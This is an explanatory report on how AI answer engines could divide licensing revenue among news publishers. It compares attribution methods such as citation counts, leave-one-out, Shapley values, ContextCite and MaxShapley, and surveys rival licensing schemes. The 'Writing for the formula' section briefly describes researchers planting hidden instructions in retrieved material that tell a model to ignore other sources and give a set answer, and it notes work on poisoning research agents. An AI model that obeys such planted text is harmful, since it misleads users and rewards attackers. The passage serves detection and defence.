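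By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a full launch, a named customer for text, or a second named content partner. Some customers may be using Exchange privately, but publishers deciding whether to sign can't yet name a company that pays for it.

It is also unclear how much content Exchange holds. In its March overview for Alliance members, Bria called news the first field in its network and said that legal, financial and scientific material would follow. By June, Bria was offering customers all four on its product page, including case law, earnings reports and peer-reviewed research. Bria may have signed suppliers in those fields without naming them, or it may be listing what it hopes to offer.

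Bria's technical documentation covers less than its marketing, and in May 2026 it described the attribution service for images and video only. A text version may exist inside Exchange or in private testing, but there is no public record of Bria paying a news publisher for content used in an answer.

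## How can an article's share of an AI answer be measured?

Bria divides the publishers' half of its revenue according to attribution share, the fraction of an answer, or of a period's answers, that it credits to each publisher. Reasonable methods of calculating that fraction can give the same article anything from none of the money to half of it. Bria has outlined its method for pictures but hasn't published one for text.

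### What Bria says about pictures and text

Bria's *Attribution Technology* explains that the company turns every training picture into vectors and stores them in a database. When a customer generates an image, software compares it with the database by composition, style, objects, texture, background and foreground. One photograph may match the new image's layout and another its colours. The software records the matches and their relative weights. Bria says this adds less than 50 milliseconds per image.

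According to a separate overview from Bria, training pictures whose relevance exceeds a threshold qualify for a share of the revenue, up to a maximum number of pictures. Bria gives neither the threshold nor the maximum, and a picture that just misses either one earns the photographer nothing.

Publishers Weekly quoted Vered Horesh as saying the system "measures the impact" of each training picture on each output. The method Bria describes measures resemblance, which is weaker evidence. A photographer might take two nearly identical pictures of a sunset and license only one to Bria. If the model then generated a similar sunset, both photographs would resemble it equally, although the model never trained on the second. If Bria added the second photograph to its database without retraining the model, the software would score it as highly as the first. Even the first may have made no difference,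 because the model could have learned to draw the same sunset from thousands of other pictures.

The direct way to measure a picture's effect on a generated image is to retrain the model without the picture and check whether that image becomes less likely. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes basing royalties on this kind of test. One of its experiments compared versions of a model trained on different combinations of four artists' paintings. The artist whose style an image most resembled received the largest share. Four artists give only 16 combinations, but nobody could retrain a model for every combination of Bria's 479 million pictures, and according to the paper, the shares of very small owners would probably be mostly noise. Similarity is therefore a sensible shortcut, and in that experiment it identified the same artist as retraining did.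 It is much less convincing for separating one sunset photographer's contribution from another's.

For text, Bria promises to analyse "meaning, structure, style, and factual contribution" and to measure which sources contributed as the system writes. In its overview for Alliance members, Bria says it tracks contributions "at the claim level". Neither page gives a formula, a test or a worked example.

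The two pages also leave it unclear what Bria counts. The overview ties pay to how an article contributes to each answer, but later says pay is "determined entirely by how often your content is cited". The News/Media Alliance refers to how much Bria's product uses the content, which could mean either. If an answer cites one story once for its main fact and another once for a background detail, the two would earn the same under a citation count, but the first should earn more under a measure of influence.

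On 22 November 2026, the reference manual for Bria's attribution service still covered only images and video. Anyone who wants to know how a text version could work has to look at methods published by other researchers.

### Supporting a statement and causing it

An article can support a sentence in an AI answer, meaning that the article contains the fact the sentence states. It can also cause the model to write the sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution.

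Measuring whether an article supports an answer and measuring whether it caused the answer can give different results. Suppose the local newspaper reports that the state's cap on small-business loan fees starts on 1 July, and the model misreads this and writes 1 June. The newspaper's paragraph caused the answer, but no article supports it. If the model had instead learned the correct date in training and would have written it anyway, the newspaper would support the answer without having caused it.

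A citation shows at most that a source supports the answer. Creative Commons points out in *Attribution in the Age of AI* that a system can draw on several sources in training and retrieval but list only one.

For Bria's product, paying for support is probably better than paying for influence. Bria's customers want evidence they can show to a regulator, and Exchange's verification scores also concern support. Paying purely for influence would reward the newspaper for the misread date. But a publisher that has read Bria's promise of pay by "measured influence" might reasonably expect to be paid for influence. The choice matters less for breaking news, since a model can't have learned in training about a law that passed last week.

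### Three articles and one answer

Suppose the bank's assistant retrieves three articles for the compliance officer. Articles A and B both give the date the cap starts, and only article C mentions that small lenders are exempt. The date is worth 0.6 of the answer and the exemption 0.4. The answer cites A for the date and C for the exemption.

The cheapest method is to count retrievals. If the system fetched article i a total of r(i) times, then

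share(i) = r(i) / (sum of r over all articles).

Each article gets a third. This needs nothing more than a log, but it also pays for articles that the model fetched and ignored.

Citation counting uses the same formula but replaces r(i) with c(i), the number of citations. A and C get 0.5 each. B gets nothing, even though it contained the same fact as A. The model may have cited A only because A came first in the prompt.

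A third method compares texts. The encoder turns the answer and each article into vectors, and the software divides the credit in proportion to their similarity, s(i):

share(i) = s(i) / (sum of s over all articles).

The result depends on the articles' wording, so the example doesn't determine it. Similarity is quick to compute, but it is a poor measure of whether an article supports the facts in an answer. An article reporting that the cap will *not* start on 1 July would look very similar to the answer, while a long feature that gives the correct date in its last paragraph might not.

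The remaining two methods ask what the answer would have been worth with fewer articles. Write v(S) for the value of the answer that the system could produce from a set of articles S, and N for the full set. Leave-one-out removes one article and measures the loss:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

Without A, the system can still get the date from B, so the answer keeps its full value of 1 and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Without C, the value falls to 0.6, so C scores 0.4. The scores add up to only 0.4, which leaves more than half of the money unassigned. If Bria scaled them up to distribute the whole pool, C would receive everything, even though the bank cared more about the date.

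The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. It adds the articles one at a time, records how much each one increases the value when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [ v(articles before i, plus i) − v(articles before i) ].

Three articles can be added in six orders. A comes before B in three of them and adds 0.6 each time. In the other three, B has already supplied the date, so A adds nothing. A's average is therefore 0.3, and so is B's. C adds 0.4 in every order.

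| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting retrievals | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Counting citations | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Economists like the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) set out for AI search in *MaxShapley*. First, the shares add up to the total value. Second, two articles that would add the same value to every possible set of other articles get the same share. Third, an article that never adds value gets nothing. Fourth, an article's share of two answers combined equals the sum of its shares of each, so a payer can add up the article's shares over a month of answers. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) treats the Shapley value as the reference method for dividing a small payment on every AI search answer among its sources.

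The Shapley value still depends on the definition of v. Suppose the bank considers an incomplete answer worthless, because acting on half of a rule is as bad as not knowing it. Then v is 1 for a set containing C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. C completes the answer in four of the six orders, so it gets 0.67, and A and B get 0.17 each. Someone also has to choose the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Patel and colleagues gave every point in an answer equal weight in their tests, which would make C's share 0.5.

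Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that writers, users, publishers and AI companies want different things from attribution, so no single technical solution can satisfy them all. They suggest that the affected groups negotiate the rules for each type of use. The Alliance may have negotiated such rules with Bria on its members' behalf, but if so, it hasn't published them.

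### What the better methods cost

In the example, v came from assumption. A real system has to estimate it, usually by running a language model many times.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use the probability that the model would give the same response. For a question Q, a context C containing all the retrieved text, a response R and a passage s, the leave-one-out score is

score(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s).

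If removing a passage cuts the probability of the response from 20% to 2%, the passage scores the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The model has to run once with all the passages and once with each passage removed, so scoring an answer that draws on 100 passages takes 101 runs.

Liu and colleagues found three ways to reduce the computation needed. They reused calculations that successive runs had in common. They tested whole paragraphs first, then tested individual sentences only in the important paragraphs. They also replaced the large model with a small one from the same family, which only had to score the response the large model had already written. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion, and the correlation was 0.88 for a model with 1 billion.

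Together these shortcuts made the calculation over 300 times faster, and scoring the passages then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the response. Accuracy fell by about 10% on a set of questions for which people had marked the important passages. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid leave-one-out. But AttriBoT only speeds up the same scoring method, so A and B would still get almost nothing.

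ContextCite handles duplicates better because it removes random groups of sentences instead of one at a time. Some of those groups include the starting date from both A and B, and the answer then changes. After each removal, the software records the probability p that the model would still write the statement in question. It then fits a simple equation,

log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + ...,

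in which x(i) is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The weight w(i) is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and two methods that inspect the model's internal calculations. One of those two, which scores each passage by the model's attention weights, did nearly as well as ContextCite on one model but badly on the other. An attribution system that relied on it might need rechecking whenever a customer changed models.

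AttriBoT and ContextCite both need the model's probabilities, which the companies behind proprietary models don't always provide. Bria advertises that Exchange works with any language model, including proprietary ones, so Exchange probably can't use either method for every customer.

Exact Shapley values take far more computation, because the system has to write and evaluate an answer for every combination of articles. There are 2^n − 1 combinations of n articles, which is 7 for three articles, 255 for eight and more than a million for twenty. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) reduce the number by grouping articles with similar vectors. They calculate a Shapley value for each group and divide it equally among the group's members. In the example, A and B would form one group and C another, leaving three combinations to evaluate instead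 of seven.

They tested this on 48 questions about Amazon products, each with eight customer reviews. For the same amount of computing, grouping was more accurate than the standard approximations. They also compared two simple rules with exact Shapley values. Dividing the credit equally among the reviews was off by more than 150% on average, and dividing it by relevance to the question was off by more than 30%. The first figure makes the equal split look worse than it is, because any payment to a review worth almost nothing counts as an enormous percentage error. Still, the comparison suggests that Bria could improve greatly on an equal split, even with a fairly crude measure of relevance.

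MaxShapley comes closest to Bria's phrase about tracking at the claim level. It needs only the question, the finished answer and the articles, so it would work with any customer's model. A separate language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each article supports each one. The value of a set of articles is then

v(S) = sum over key points j of w(j) × (the best support score for j in S),

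where w(j) is the weight of the point. With this definition, exact Shapley values take only simple arithmetic. Suppose A supports the starting date with a score of 0.9 and B, which is vaguer, with 0.5. They share the first 0.5 equally, and A alone gets the remaining 0.4. A ends up with 0.65 and B with 0.25.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six sources each. On one of their three sets of questions, the sources it chose as relevant had an overlap score of 0.88 with the sources people chose, where 1 is a perfect match. It used 5.4% of the text processing that exact Shapley values required, and the best competing approximation needed 15 times as much as MaxShapley for similar quality. The overlap score measures whether the method finds the right articles, but it is little help in judging whether the method pays them the right amounts. MaxShapley's rankings agreed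 strongly with those from exact Shapley values on two sets and moderately on the third, which contained messier material. The evidence is therefore stronger that it can separate useful articles from useless ones than that it can divide money among the useful ones.

MaxShapley also measures how well an article supports the answer, not how much the article influenced it. It never reruns the model that generated the answer, so it credits any article that contains the starting date, even one the model didn't use. That may suit Bria's product, but there is no evidence that Bria uses this method or a similar one.

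Language models are also unreliable judges. When Patel and colleagues had one grade whole answers, two that meant the same thing received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. To reduce such swings, they had the model score each point in an answer separately. The order of the articles also mattered. In a test on 30 questions, the overlap score was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random, so a publisher could gain or lose credit because of its article's position in the list. The researchers shuffled the articles before each step so that the order would not consistently favour any publisher.

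A payer could save money by examining only a sample of answers and scaling up the results, as *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* suggests for training royalties. This works well for large publishers, but small ones would need a larger sample or a longer accounting period. If Bria examined 1% of answers, a local paper whose stories supported 50 answers a month would have about a 60% chance of earning nothing in a given month and would earn far too much in other months.

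None of these experiments involves agents that run many searches before they answer. An article may influence such an agent's answer only by prompting a later search. To find out what the answer would have been without that article, the system would have to repeat the whole investigation.

### When other outlets rewrite a story

Suppose A's reporter discovered the starting date by reading the bill, and B rewrote her story an hour later. Leave-one-out gives A nothing for its scoop, because B's copy can replace it. The Shapley value gives A half of what it would have earned alone. A citation count gives A everything or nothing for the date, depending on which article the model cited. If nineteen other newspapers rewrote the story and the system considered all twenty versions, the Shapley value would give A 0.6 ÷ 20, or 0.03, while C would still earn 0.4 for the less important fact.

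Rewriting on this scale is normal for big stories. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 2,000 questions about the war between Iran and the United States that people typed into a major search engine during one hour in June 2026. A language model broke the retrieved articles into individual facts and comments and matched them across 1,375 publishers. The average fact or comment cited in an answer had appeared at 22.4 publishers. The average was 35.1 for news facts and 5.6 for comments.

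An equal split among everyone who carried an item therefore pays better for opinion than for reporting. If 35 papers carry a fact, each gets a thirty-fifth of what one paper would get for a comment that nobody copied. The local paper might earn more from an editorial about the fee cap than from the story that revealed the cap.

The researchers compared the equal split with a rule that pays only the first publisher of each fact or comment. Both are Shapley values, under different definitions of what a set of publishers is worth. Established outlets with large newsrooms received about 42% of the money under the equal split and between 46% and 50% under the first-publisher rule. The change was much greater for some individual publishers, including one established outlet whose share rose from 0.62% to 4.70%.

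Paying only the first publisher has serious drawbacks. More than a third of the publishers that had contributed to the answers received nothing, which would give them little reason to join. The rule also depends on accurate publication times, and only a third of the established outlets' pages had exact ones. One specialised information site jumped from 95th place to 4th, which the researchers attribute to its timestamps rather than scoops. Publishing first also doesn't prove that a paper did the reporting, since two reporters can find the same fact independently and publish it an hour apart. A compromise that gave the first publisher a bonus and divided the rest would probably be more acceptable to most members than either extreme.

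Mobius and colleagues also found that a system can't apply any of these rules properly if it looks only at the articles it retrieved for one question. In those small sets, 86% of the cited facts and comments seemed to come from a single publisher, because the system had left out the other papers before it divided the credit. All the payment rules therefore gave nearly the same result. To reward original reporting, the system would need an index of who published each fact and when, built before anyone asked a question.

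The index also cut the length of the prompts by 54%, because the model read each repeated fact once instead of many times. The researchers had no verified data to check how accurately their software matched facts, but simulated errors in up to a fifth of the records barely changed the difference between the rules. Their results come from a single, exceptionally well-covered story, whereas a story about a state fee cap will have far fewer copies and one about a school board meeting may have none.

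Bria could build such an index only from the articles it has licensed. If B has joined and A hasn't, B may collect the full 0.6 for A's reporting, which gives A a reason to join. Once A joins, B's share for the same story falls.

### Writing for the formula

Once publishers earn money from retrievals or citations, they have a reason to produce whatever gets retrieved or cited. Marketers already adapt web pages so that AI systems retrieve and cite them, a practice called "generative engine optimization". *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Aggarwal and colleagues found that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics could affect whether a source appeared in an answer.

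*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes software that prompts leading language models to explain which pages they prefer, turns the explanations into rules and rewrites pages to follow them. On three sets of test questions, the rewritten pages became more prominent in the answers, which remained as useful as before.

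Techniques that work in laboratory tests may not work in a live system. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) objects that earlier tests gave the rewritten page directly to the model. In practice the page must first appear in the search results, and a rewrite that makes the model more likely to use the page could make the page less likely to appear there. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of these techniques had no effect or made matters worse, while ordinary search engine optimisation still worked. So publishers can probably influence how often an AI system uses their articles, but not as easily as consultants selling the service might suggest.

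Some of this would do no harm. For example, stating the starting date clearly in the first paragraph also helps human readers. But it would still move money from papers that don't know the tricks to papers that do, without any change in the reporting.

Hidden instructions are more dangerous. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in retrieved material for the model to ignore everything else and give a particular answer. When the attack worked, ContextCite identified the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which makes it a good detector. But under a payment formula based on influence alone, the attacker would earn the most, which is another reason to check that an article supports the answer.

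Copying can also increase a publisher's share. If B's owner opens a second website and republishes the story there, three articles contain the starting date and each gets 0.2. The owner collects 0.4 instead of 0.3, and A falls from 0.3 to 0.2. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* acknowledges the same weakness in its own formula for training data. The index that Mobius and colleagues propose would credit a publisher once for each fact, however many of its articles repeated it. To keep B's owner from gaining this way, the index would also have to record that both websites belong to the same company.

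Bria has a contract with every publisher and knows whom it is paying, so it is in a better position here than a search engine. It could treat websites with the same owner as one publisher and expel anyone who planted instructions. Whether the contract allows this is not public.

### Checking the payer's measurements

Digiday reported that Bria itself determines how much of a publisher's content an answer used. This creates a conflict of interest, because Bria calculates what it owes. The conflict is limited if publishers always receive half of the revenue, because shifting credit from one publisher to another then doesn't change what Bria keeps.

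Bria does gain when it can credit part of an answer to nobody. Leave-one-out leaves 0.6 of the example uncredited, and the contract would have to specify whether the money for that share goes to publishers or stays with Bria. The same problem arises when an answer relies on facts from the model's training. Even an honest mistake could go uncorrected for a long time, since Bria loses nothing if it pays the wrong newspaper.

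Bria responds to such worries by saying that its results are reproducible and logged. It says of its image system that identical outputs always produce identical attribution, with "zero randomness". On its page for text publishers, it promises reproducible attribution for every output, and according to the overview for Alliance members, it logs every use. These would be real advantages, especially since the scores of language-model judges can vary so much. If Bria keeps the records, an accountant could repeat a calculation and expect the same result.

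A repeatable calculation can still be wrong. A program that gave all the credit to whichever article came first alphabetically would give the same result every time. The rule for images would also cause problems if Bria applied it to text unchanged. Two banks might receive the same sentence about the fee cap, one from A's article and the other from B's. A system that looked only at the finished sentence would have to divide the credit the same way both times.

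The logs may also contain too little to check the result. When customers run Bria's image models on their own computers, Bria records enough to calculate payments but not enough to reconstruct the images. This protects the customer's secrets but prevents an auditor from comparing the record with the image. Customers who send their images to Bria's attribution service can't check the credits from the reply, because Bria calculates the attribution later and the reply doesn't include it. Banks will probably be at least as protective of their employees' questions.

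For a proper audit, an independent examiner would need a sample of complete transactions, each with the question, the answer, the exact passages the system retrieved and their order, and the model version. The examiner would also need the attribution formula, its thresholds and weights, and the sales records connecting each answer to a payment. With these, the examiner could recalculate the shares, ask people whether the credited articles support the claims, and rerun some answers with articles removed. The examiner should choose the sample and include answers that gave a publisher no credit, because a publisher can't spot a missing payment in a report that lists only the payments it received.

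Confidential records could still be examined if the examiner agreed not to show them to publishers. An examiner could also put test questions to Exchange whose answers appear in only one newspaper's story, and check whether that newspaper is credited. This would involve no customer data, and the Alliance could do it for every member.

Mobius and colleagues doubt that publishers could ever verify attribution that a system calculates while it answers, since they can't see the prompt or run the model again. They would instead base payment on the index of facts. Each publisher could inspect its entries, see who else carried the same facts and dispute the recorded times. They would keep methods such as ContextCite for checking that a model really used the sources it cites. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has its own marketplace for publishers' content, so they have an interest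 in how such systems develop. Still, a local editor could contest a record showing that her paper published the starting date second more effectively than an unexplained score of 0.3.

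## How does the deal compare with other ways of selling news to AI companies?

A newspaper that signs with Bria can reportedly sell the same articles elsewhere, and by late 2026 it had several other options. These differ most in whether a buyer has already committed money and in who loses if few people use the product. Bria promises half of its revenue, with no known minimum payment.

### ProRata's similar licence

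The Alliance's other opt-in licence, with ProRata, has nearly the same structure. ProRata built Gist, an AI search engine that answers questions using only licensed articles. According to the News/Media Alliance, ProRata pays publishers 50% of all Gist revenue and uses its own attribution technology to divide it among them. Gist's revenue comes from advertisers, while Bria's is supposed to come from banks and other businesses. Gist opened in December 2024, fifteen months before the Bria deal, so its history is probably the best evidence of how such a licence can turn out.

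Publishers signed up readily with ProRata, which claimed 500 of them by June 2025, according to Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata's generative AI licensing model*. A month later, Tobitt (2025), in *Prorata*, gave a more precise count of almost 100 agreements covering more than 500 titles. If Bria ever announces a total, whether it refers to contracts or titles would be worth checking.

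Readers were harder to attract. Digiday reported an outside estimate of about 36,000 visits to Gist's website in April 2025, and ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, said it had 100,000 visitors in May. If each April visit brought in five cents of advertising, which is a generous assumption, the month's revenue would be $1,800. Publishers would share $900 of that, an average of $1.80 for each of the 500 titles. Gross said payments would begin at the end of June 2025 but declined to disclose the company's advertising revenue. ProRata doesn't appear to have published a figure for payments since then.

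ProRata pays nothing upfront, so publishers had little to lose except the effort of joining. Some also expected to gain little. Patrick Hainault, an executive at the owner of Fast Company and Inc., told Digiday that his company was "not anticipating an immediate boon".

The company also kept changing how it planned to make money. It first planned to charge for subscriptions, then switched to advertising. Annelies Jansen, its chief business officer, told Tobitt it switched because publishers already understood advertising. By the summer of 2025 Gross was calling Gist's own website a demonstration and putting his hopes in Gist search boxes on publishers' sites. These could draw on articles from hundreds of other publishers, since readers' questions often go beyond what one publisher's archive covers. Our local newspaper might have earned something when a reader of a national business magazine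 asked about the state's cap on loan fees.

By June 2026 ProRata's emphasis had moved again. Its *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's New Ad Format* (2026) calls Gist an "AI visibility platform". Gist's new Question Bar suggests questions on article pages and answers them from the publisher's content, and advertisers can sponsor the questions. Gist also sells brands a service for measuring and improving how they appear in other companies' AI answers, which marketers already practise as "generative engine optimization". ProRata expected Gist to be answering more than a billion questions a month by the end of September, but its announcement gives no revenue figure.

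A bar that uses only the host's articles gives the host extra advertising space but produces no royalties for a local paper whose stories are in the shared collection. That paper could install the bar itself, but its income would then depend on how many people read its pages, which was the problem licensing was supposed to ease. ProRata hasn't said it is abandoning the shared collection, and the Alliance was still offering the licence in June 2026. But a licence can stay in force while the company behind it puts its effort into something else, and publishers that sign with Bria are taking the same risk.

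ProRata's public terms also show that a publisher's income can depend on which revenue a company shares. The licence covers Gist and ProRata's attribution technology, which ProRata also planned to sell to other AI companies. In an offer to Alliance members, ProRata says it would compare those companies' answers with the members' articles. It also says that content owners always receive half of revenues, but the Alliance's page applies the 50% only to revenue from the answer engine. Under the page's wording, ProRata could use a newspaper's articles to earn attribution fees without sharing those fees with the newspaper.

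Publishers can check their credit more easily on Gist than in Bria's product. Gist shows each publisher's percentage in a bar beside every answer, which Jansen, in *Where to next*, compares to a nutrition label. An editor can ask Gist about her own paper's scoop and see what credit it gets, which she can't do with an assistant inside a bank.

In August 2025 the AI search company Perplexity promised publishers 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a new subscription, and set aside $42.5 million for its first partners, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Setting money aside puts some of the risk of low early demand on Perplexity. Neither ProRata nor Bria has announced anything similar.

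### The Internet Licensing Collective and Yahoo

The Internet Licensing Collective goes further than the Alliance, because it negotiates with AI companies itself, collects the money and passes it on. It is a nonprofit, co-founded by Doug Leeds, that began as the RSL Collective. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state in machine-readable form how AI systems may use its content and at what price.

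The Collective launched under its new name in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to the press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Its first licensee is Yahoo, for Scout, an AI search engine that opened to the American public in January.

Yahoo pays a single blanket fee for access to everything in the collection. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Leeds wouldn't disclose the amount. He said it depends on "demand-side revenue", presumably what Scout earns from its users and advertisers, and the percentage rises as that revenue grows. A low starting percentage makes it cheaper for new companies to buy a licence, but it also means that publishers share the risk that Scout fails, unless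 Yahoo has guaranteed a minimum.

The Collective divides the fee according to how a licensee uses each publisher's content. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes the main rules from Guaglione's report. A publisher's share depends on whether the AI system retrieves its content, grounds an answer in it or displays it, and on whether the answer credits the publisher. For example, a publisher whose article was used only to check a fact might receive less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results displayed under its name.

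In the earlier example of three articles about the fee cap, Scout might display the starting date and credit article A, display the exemption for small lenders and credit article C, and use article B only to confirm the date. With invented weights of 3 points for a credited display and 1 for a check, A and C would each get 3/7 of the money, or 43%, and B would get 14%. Counting citations would give B nothing, so this rule gives a little more to publishers that the system used but didn't name, although A would still be lucky that Scout credited it rather than B. Leeds has promised "clear, incentive-aligned allocation rules", and the actual weights will matter a great deal to members.

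Someone also has to record how Scout used each article, and it isn't clear how well the Collective can check those records. Scout mainly uses Anthropic's Claude model and finds web sources through a Microsoft Bing service, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Some of the data on what Scout retrieved may therefore originate with a company that has no contract with the Collective.

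Joining the Collective costs nothing. In *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026), John Boyden, the organisation's head of partnerships, explained that a publisher can join one month and leave the next, and can make its own deals in the meantime. The Collective keeps a percentage of the revenue to cover its costs, as the American music-royalty society ASCAP does. For the local newspaper, it complements Bria well, because Scout competes for the paper's readers at home and income from it would partly make up for lost visits.

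Yahoo's signature is much weaker evidence that AI companies are willing to pay than a licence from OpenAI or Google would be. Yahoo also publishes a great deal of news. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* reported that it had joined the RSL Collective by the collective's launch in September 2025, so it already supported the scheme, and it might get some of its fee back as a publisher.

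### Factiva's royalties from companies

Bria's closest competitor is Factiva, the business-information service of Wall Street Journal publisher Dow Jones. Factiva licenses articles for companies' internal AI systems, and it already had corporate customers and a network of 30,000 publishers when it began doing so. By February 2025 nearly 5,000 publishers had joined its AI marketplace, up from 2,000 before the launch, according to Axios' *Dow Jones expands AI marketplace to nearly 5,000 publishers* (2025). MediaPost's *A Fair Shake For Publishers* later counted more than 8,000 news and business sources, but the two figures may not be comparable, since one publisher can own many sources.

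According to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*, Factiva first asks a client how many people will use the content and whether it is for internal work or for something like a research report, which counts as a separate use. Factiva's staff then work with the client's technology department to check that articles can't leak, and they check again periodically. Software records each use, and publishers receive a royalty for each query that retrieves their work.

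For the bank, this might mean telling Factiva about a compliance assistant with 400 users, and asking for separate permission before putting the assistant's answers in a customer newsletter. Factiva would know which bank was using the local newspaper's stories and why. Bria plans to let other software firms resell its system under their own names. That could reach more banks, but it makes it harder to track who is using the stories and for what purpose.

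Payment per query may also protect publishers from discounts, which Bria's revenue share doesn't do. If the royalty is a fixed sum, Factiva could cut its prices to win a client without reducing what the newspaper earns from each query. Digiday didn't report Factiva's rate, whether it is fixed, or the total royalties paid.

Emma O'Brian, Factiva's general manager, told Digiday that because Dow Jones owns the Wall Street Journal, it would never sign an AI deal "we wouldn't ourselves sign". That is some reassurance, but terms that suit a famous national newspaper may not suit a weekly. Dow Jones also supplies some of the articles in Factiva, including those from Barron's and its newswires, so it competes with the publishers it represents for a share of the same queries.

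Older collecting societies are also entering this market. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center has added AI use to its licences for companies. It pays every six months and estimates use from samples and surveys, a method that is cheap to run but can miss a small paper that clients use only occasionally. Britain's Publishers' Licensing Services pays out more than £50 million a year, half of it from corporate licences. Its chief executive, Tom West, told Digiday that it was too early to estimate how much AI would add.

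With both Factiva and Bria, publishers bear the risk that few customers will want their articles. But Factiva already has clients paying for news, while Bria has yet to name one. A local paper deciding which to try first should probably choose Factiva, if Factiva wants its content.

### Direct deals with AI companies

The largest reported sums are still in private contracts. News Corp, which owns Dow Jones, signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). In October, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that OpenAI had signed about 20 publishers and faced a similar number of lawsuits. At the end of November, Condé Nast became the latest large publisher to agree a multi-year licence with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies,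 2026). Rob Kelly, who tracks such agreements, had logged 99 by September, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026).

A fixed annual fee puts the risk of low demand on the AI company. Even if users of Meta's assistant never asked about the news, Meta would still owe whatever part of the fee it had guaranteed, though the phrase "up to $50 million" suggests that it hasn't guaranteed the full amount. Some newer contracts move this risk back to publishers. In 2026, Reach, which owns Britain's Mirror and Express, agreed to let Amazon use its content in the Nova model and the Alexa assistant in return for payment based on use.

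Direct deals also vary in what they cover. The New York Times's agreement with Amazon, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts of the newspaper's work and train its models on it. Kelly finds that training is disappearing from newer deals. Google's first AI agreements with publishers, from December 2025, don't mention licensing and build on existing partnerships.

Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* found that AI licensing was becoming a meaningful source of growth in early 2026 for publishers able to get these contracts. But the contracts haven't protected publishers' traffic. Brookings reports that publishers with deals used to get noticeably more clicks from AI products than those without, and that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, as click-through rates fell to about a sixth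 of their earlier level.

A publisher with a direct deal may also know less about how its articles are used than a member of a revenue-sharing scheme. News Machines explains that the AI company can track what its systems fetch and for what purpose, but the publisher often can't. David Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's contract with OpenAI, says the early deals weren't built around usage data. If Bria delivers its promised reports, members would have figures that some much larger publishers lack.

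Very few of those members could get a direct deal instead. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026) that training licences go mostly to famous news sources and to companies that can aggregate a lot of content. Lawsuits can also lead to contracts, though a paper with two reporters can't afford to sue. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

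### Marketplaces and charges per visit

Some services fall between private contracts and collective licences by letting publishers offer their content to any AI company that wants it. Microsoft runs one, the Publisher Content Marketplace, where each publisher sets its own licensing terms and is paid based on the value of its content, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream*. This gives a local newspaper more formal control than Bria's contract, which it can only accept or refuse, but the newspaper benefits from that control only if a buyer accepts its terms.

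Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and opened a market where AI companies can pay for access to sites. TollBit offers a similar service. Davies's *AI payouts may be entering a new era* distinguishes pay-per-crawl, in which an AI company pays each time its bot visits a page, from pay-per-query, in which the company pays each time it uses the content to answer a question.

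Payment per crawl and payment per query can bring in very different amounts. Suppose the newspaper charges two cents either way, and an AI company's bot collects the story about the fee cap once, stores it and uses it in 500 answers. The newspaper earns two cents if it is paid per crawl and $10 if it is paid per query. It could raise its price per crawl, but it would have to guess in advance how popular the story would be. It could also forbid storage, if it could detect breaches. Charging per crawl works better for a page that changes constantly, such as election results, because the bot has to keep returning.

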